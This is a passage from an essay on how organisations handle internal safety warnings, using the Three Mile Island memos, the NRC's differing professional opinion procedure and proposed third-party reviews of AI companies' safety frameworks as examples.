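A more serious problem for downside assessment is that the reward depends on a penalty. A fault in a legal product may never lead to a fine, and if a warning prevents the harm, there is nothing to punish. Someone hoping for 20% of a fine also gains by waiting until the offence has grown and the fine is larger, although the commission can reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

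### The right to a written answer

A warning can fail without anybody rejecting it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut off the emergency cooling water. Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote memos urging the company to give operators clearer instructions. Colleagues in another department had doubts about the advice, and the question went unresolved for more than a year. The company had still not sent new instructions by March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, made much the same mistake.

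The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure that makes this kind of drift harder. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can submit a written "differing professional opinion". A small panel, which normally includes someone the employee nominated, investigates and reports to a senior manager. The manager must then explain the decision to the employee in writing, and the employee can appeal.

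In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used the procedure to argue that earthquakes on newly studied faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted the plant closed until its owner showed it was safe. The panel and the managers disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. But the commission published his argument and its reply, so outside experts could judge both.

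A duty to answer by a deadline lets anyone see when managers haven't replied. It also makes them give a reason that others can test. The controllers in Washington never learned why the FAA hadn't moved the helicopter route, so they couldn't correct any mistake in its reasoning. The FAA did explain why it refused to mark hotspots, but its reason was about the definition of a word, not about whether aircraft might collide. A bad answer like this would still satisfy the duty. Allowing an appeal to someone outside the original chain of command gives some protection against that.

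### Talking to outside reviewers

AI companies could also let outsiders question their staff. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that independent reviewers check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised such reviews.

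Employees may also hold back, both for the reasons that keep them quiet with their own managers and, as Homewood and colleagues mention, because they worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. An employee with shares in the company may lose money by delaying a profitable model, and so may every colleague. Honest answers can also create legal trouble, since a record that staff knew of a danger may later help to prove negligence.

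Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews that staff can reasonably trust to be anonymous, and a clear statement of what confidentiality agreements allow. Leaving out names may not be enough. If only two people worked on a test and the reviewers interview both, a report that "a member of staff" doubted the result will identify them to their manager. Interviewing all 60 people on the wider project would hide them better, as would combining their doubts with similar ones from other teams. But a vaguer finding is harder to act on. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes the same trade-off for AI incident reports, in which the most useful details can be unusual ones that also identify somebody.

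No experiment has yet shown how much more employees of AI companies would tell a reviewer under these conditions. The company would also normally choose and pay the reviewers, who may want to be hired again. In the most demanding version of the proposal, a company would publish a summary of the findings and delay certain actions until it complied with the key parts of its policy. In the least demanding version, it would announce only that a review took place and would delay nothing, so the model could be released on schedule whatever employees told the reviewers.
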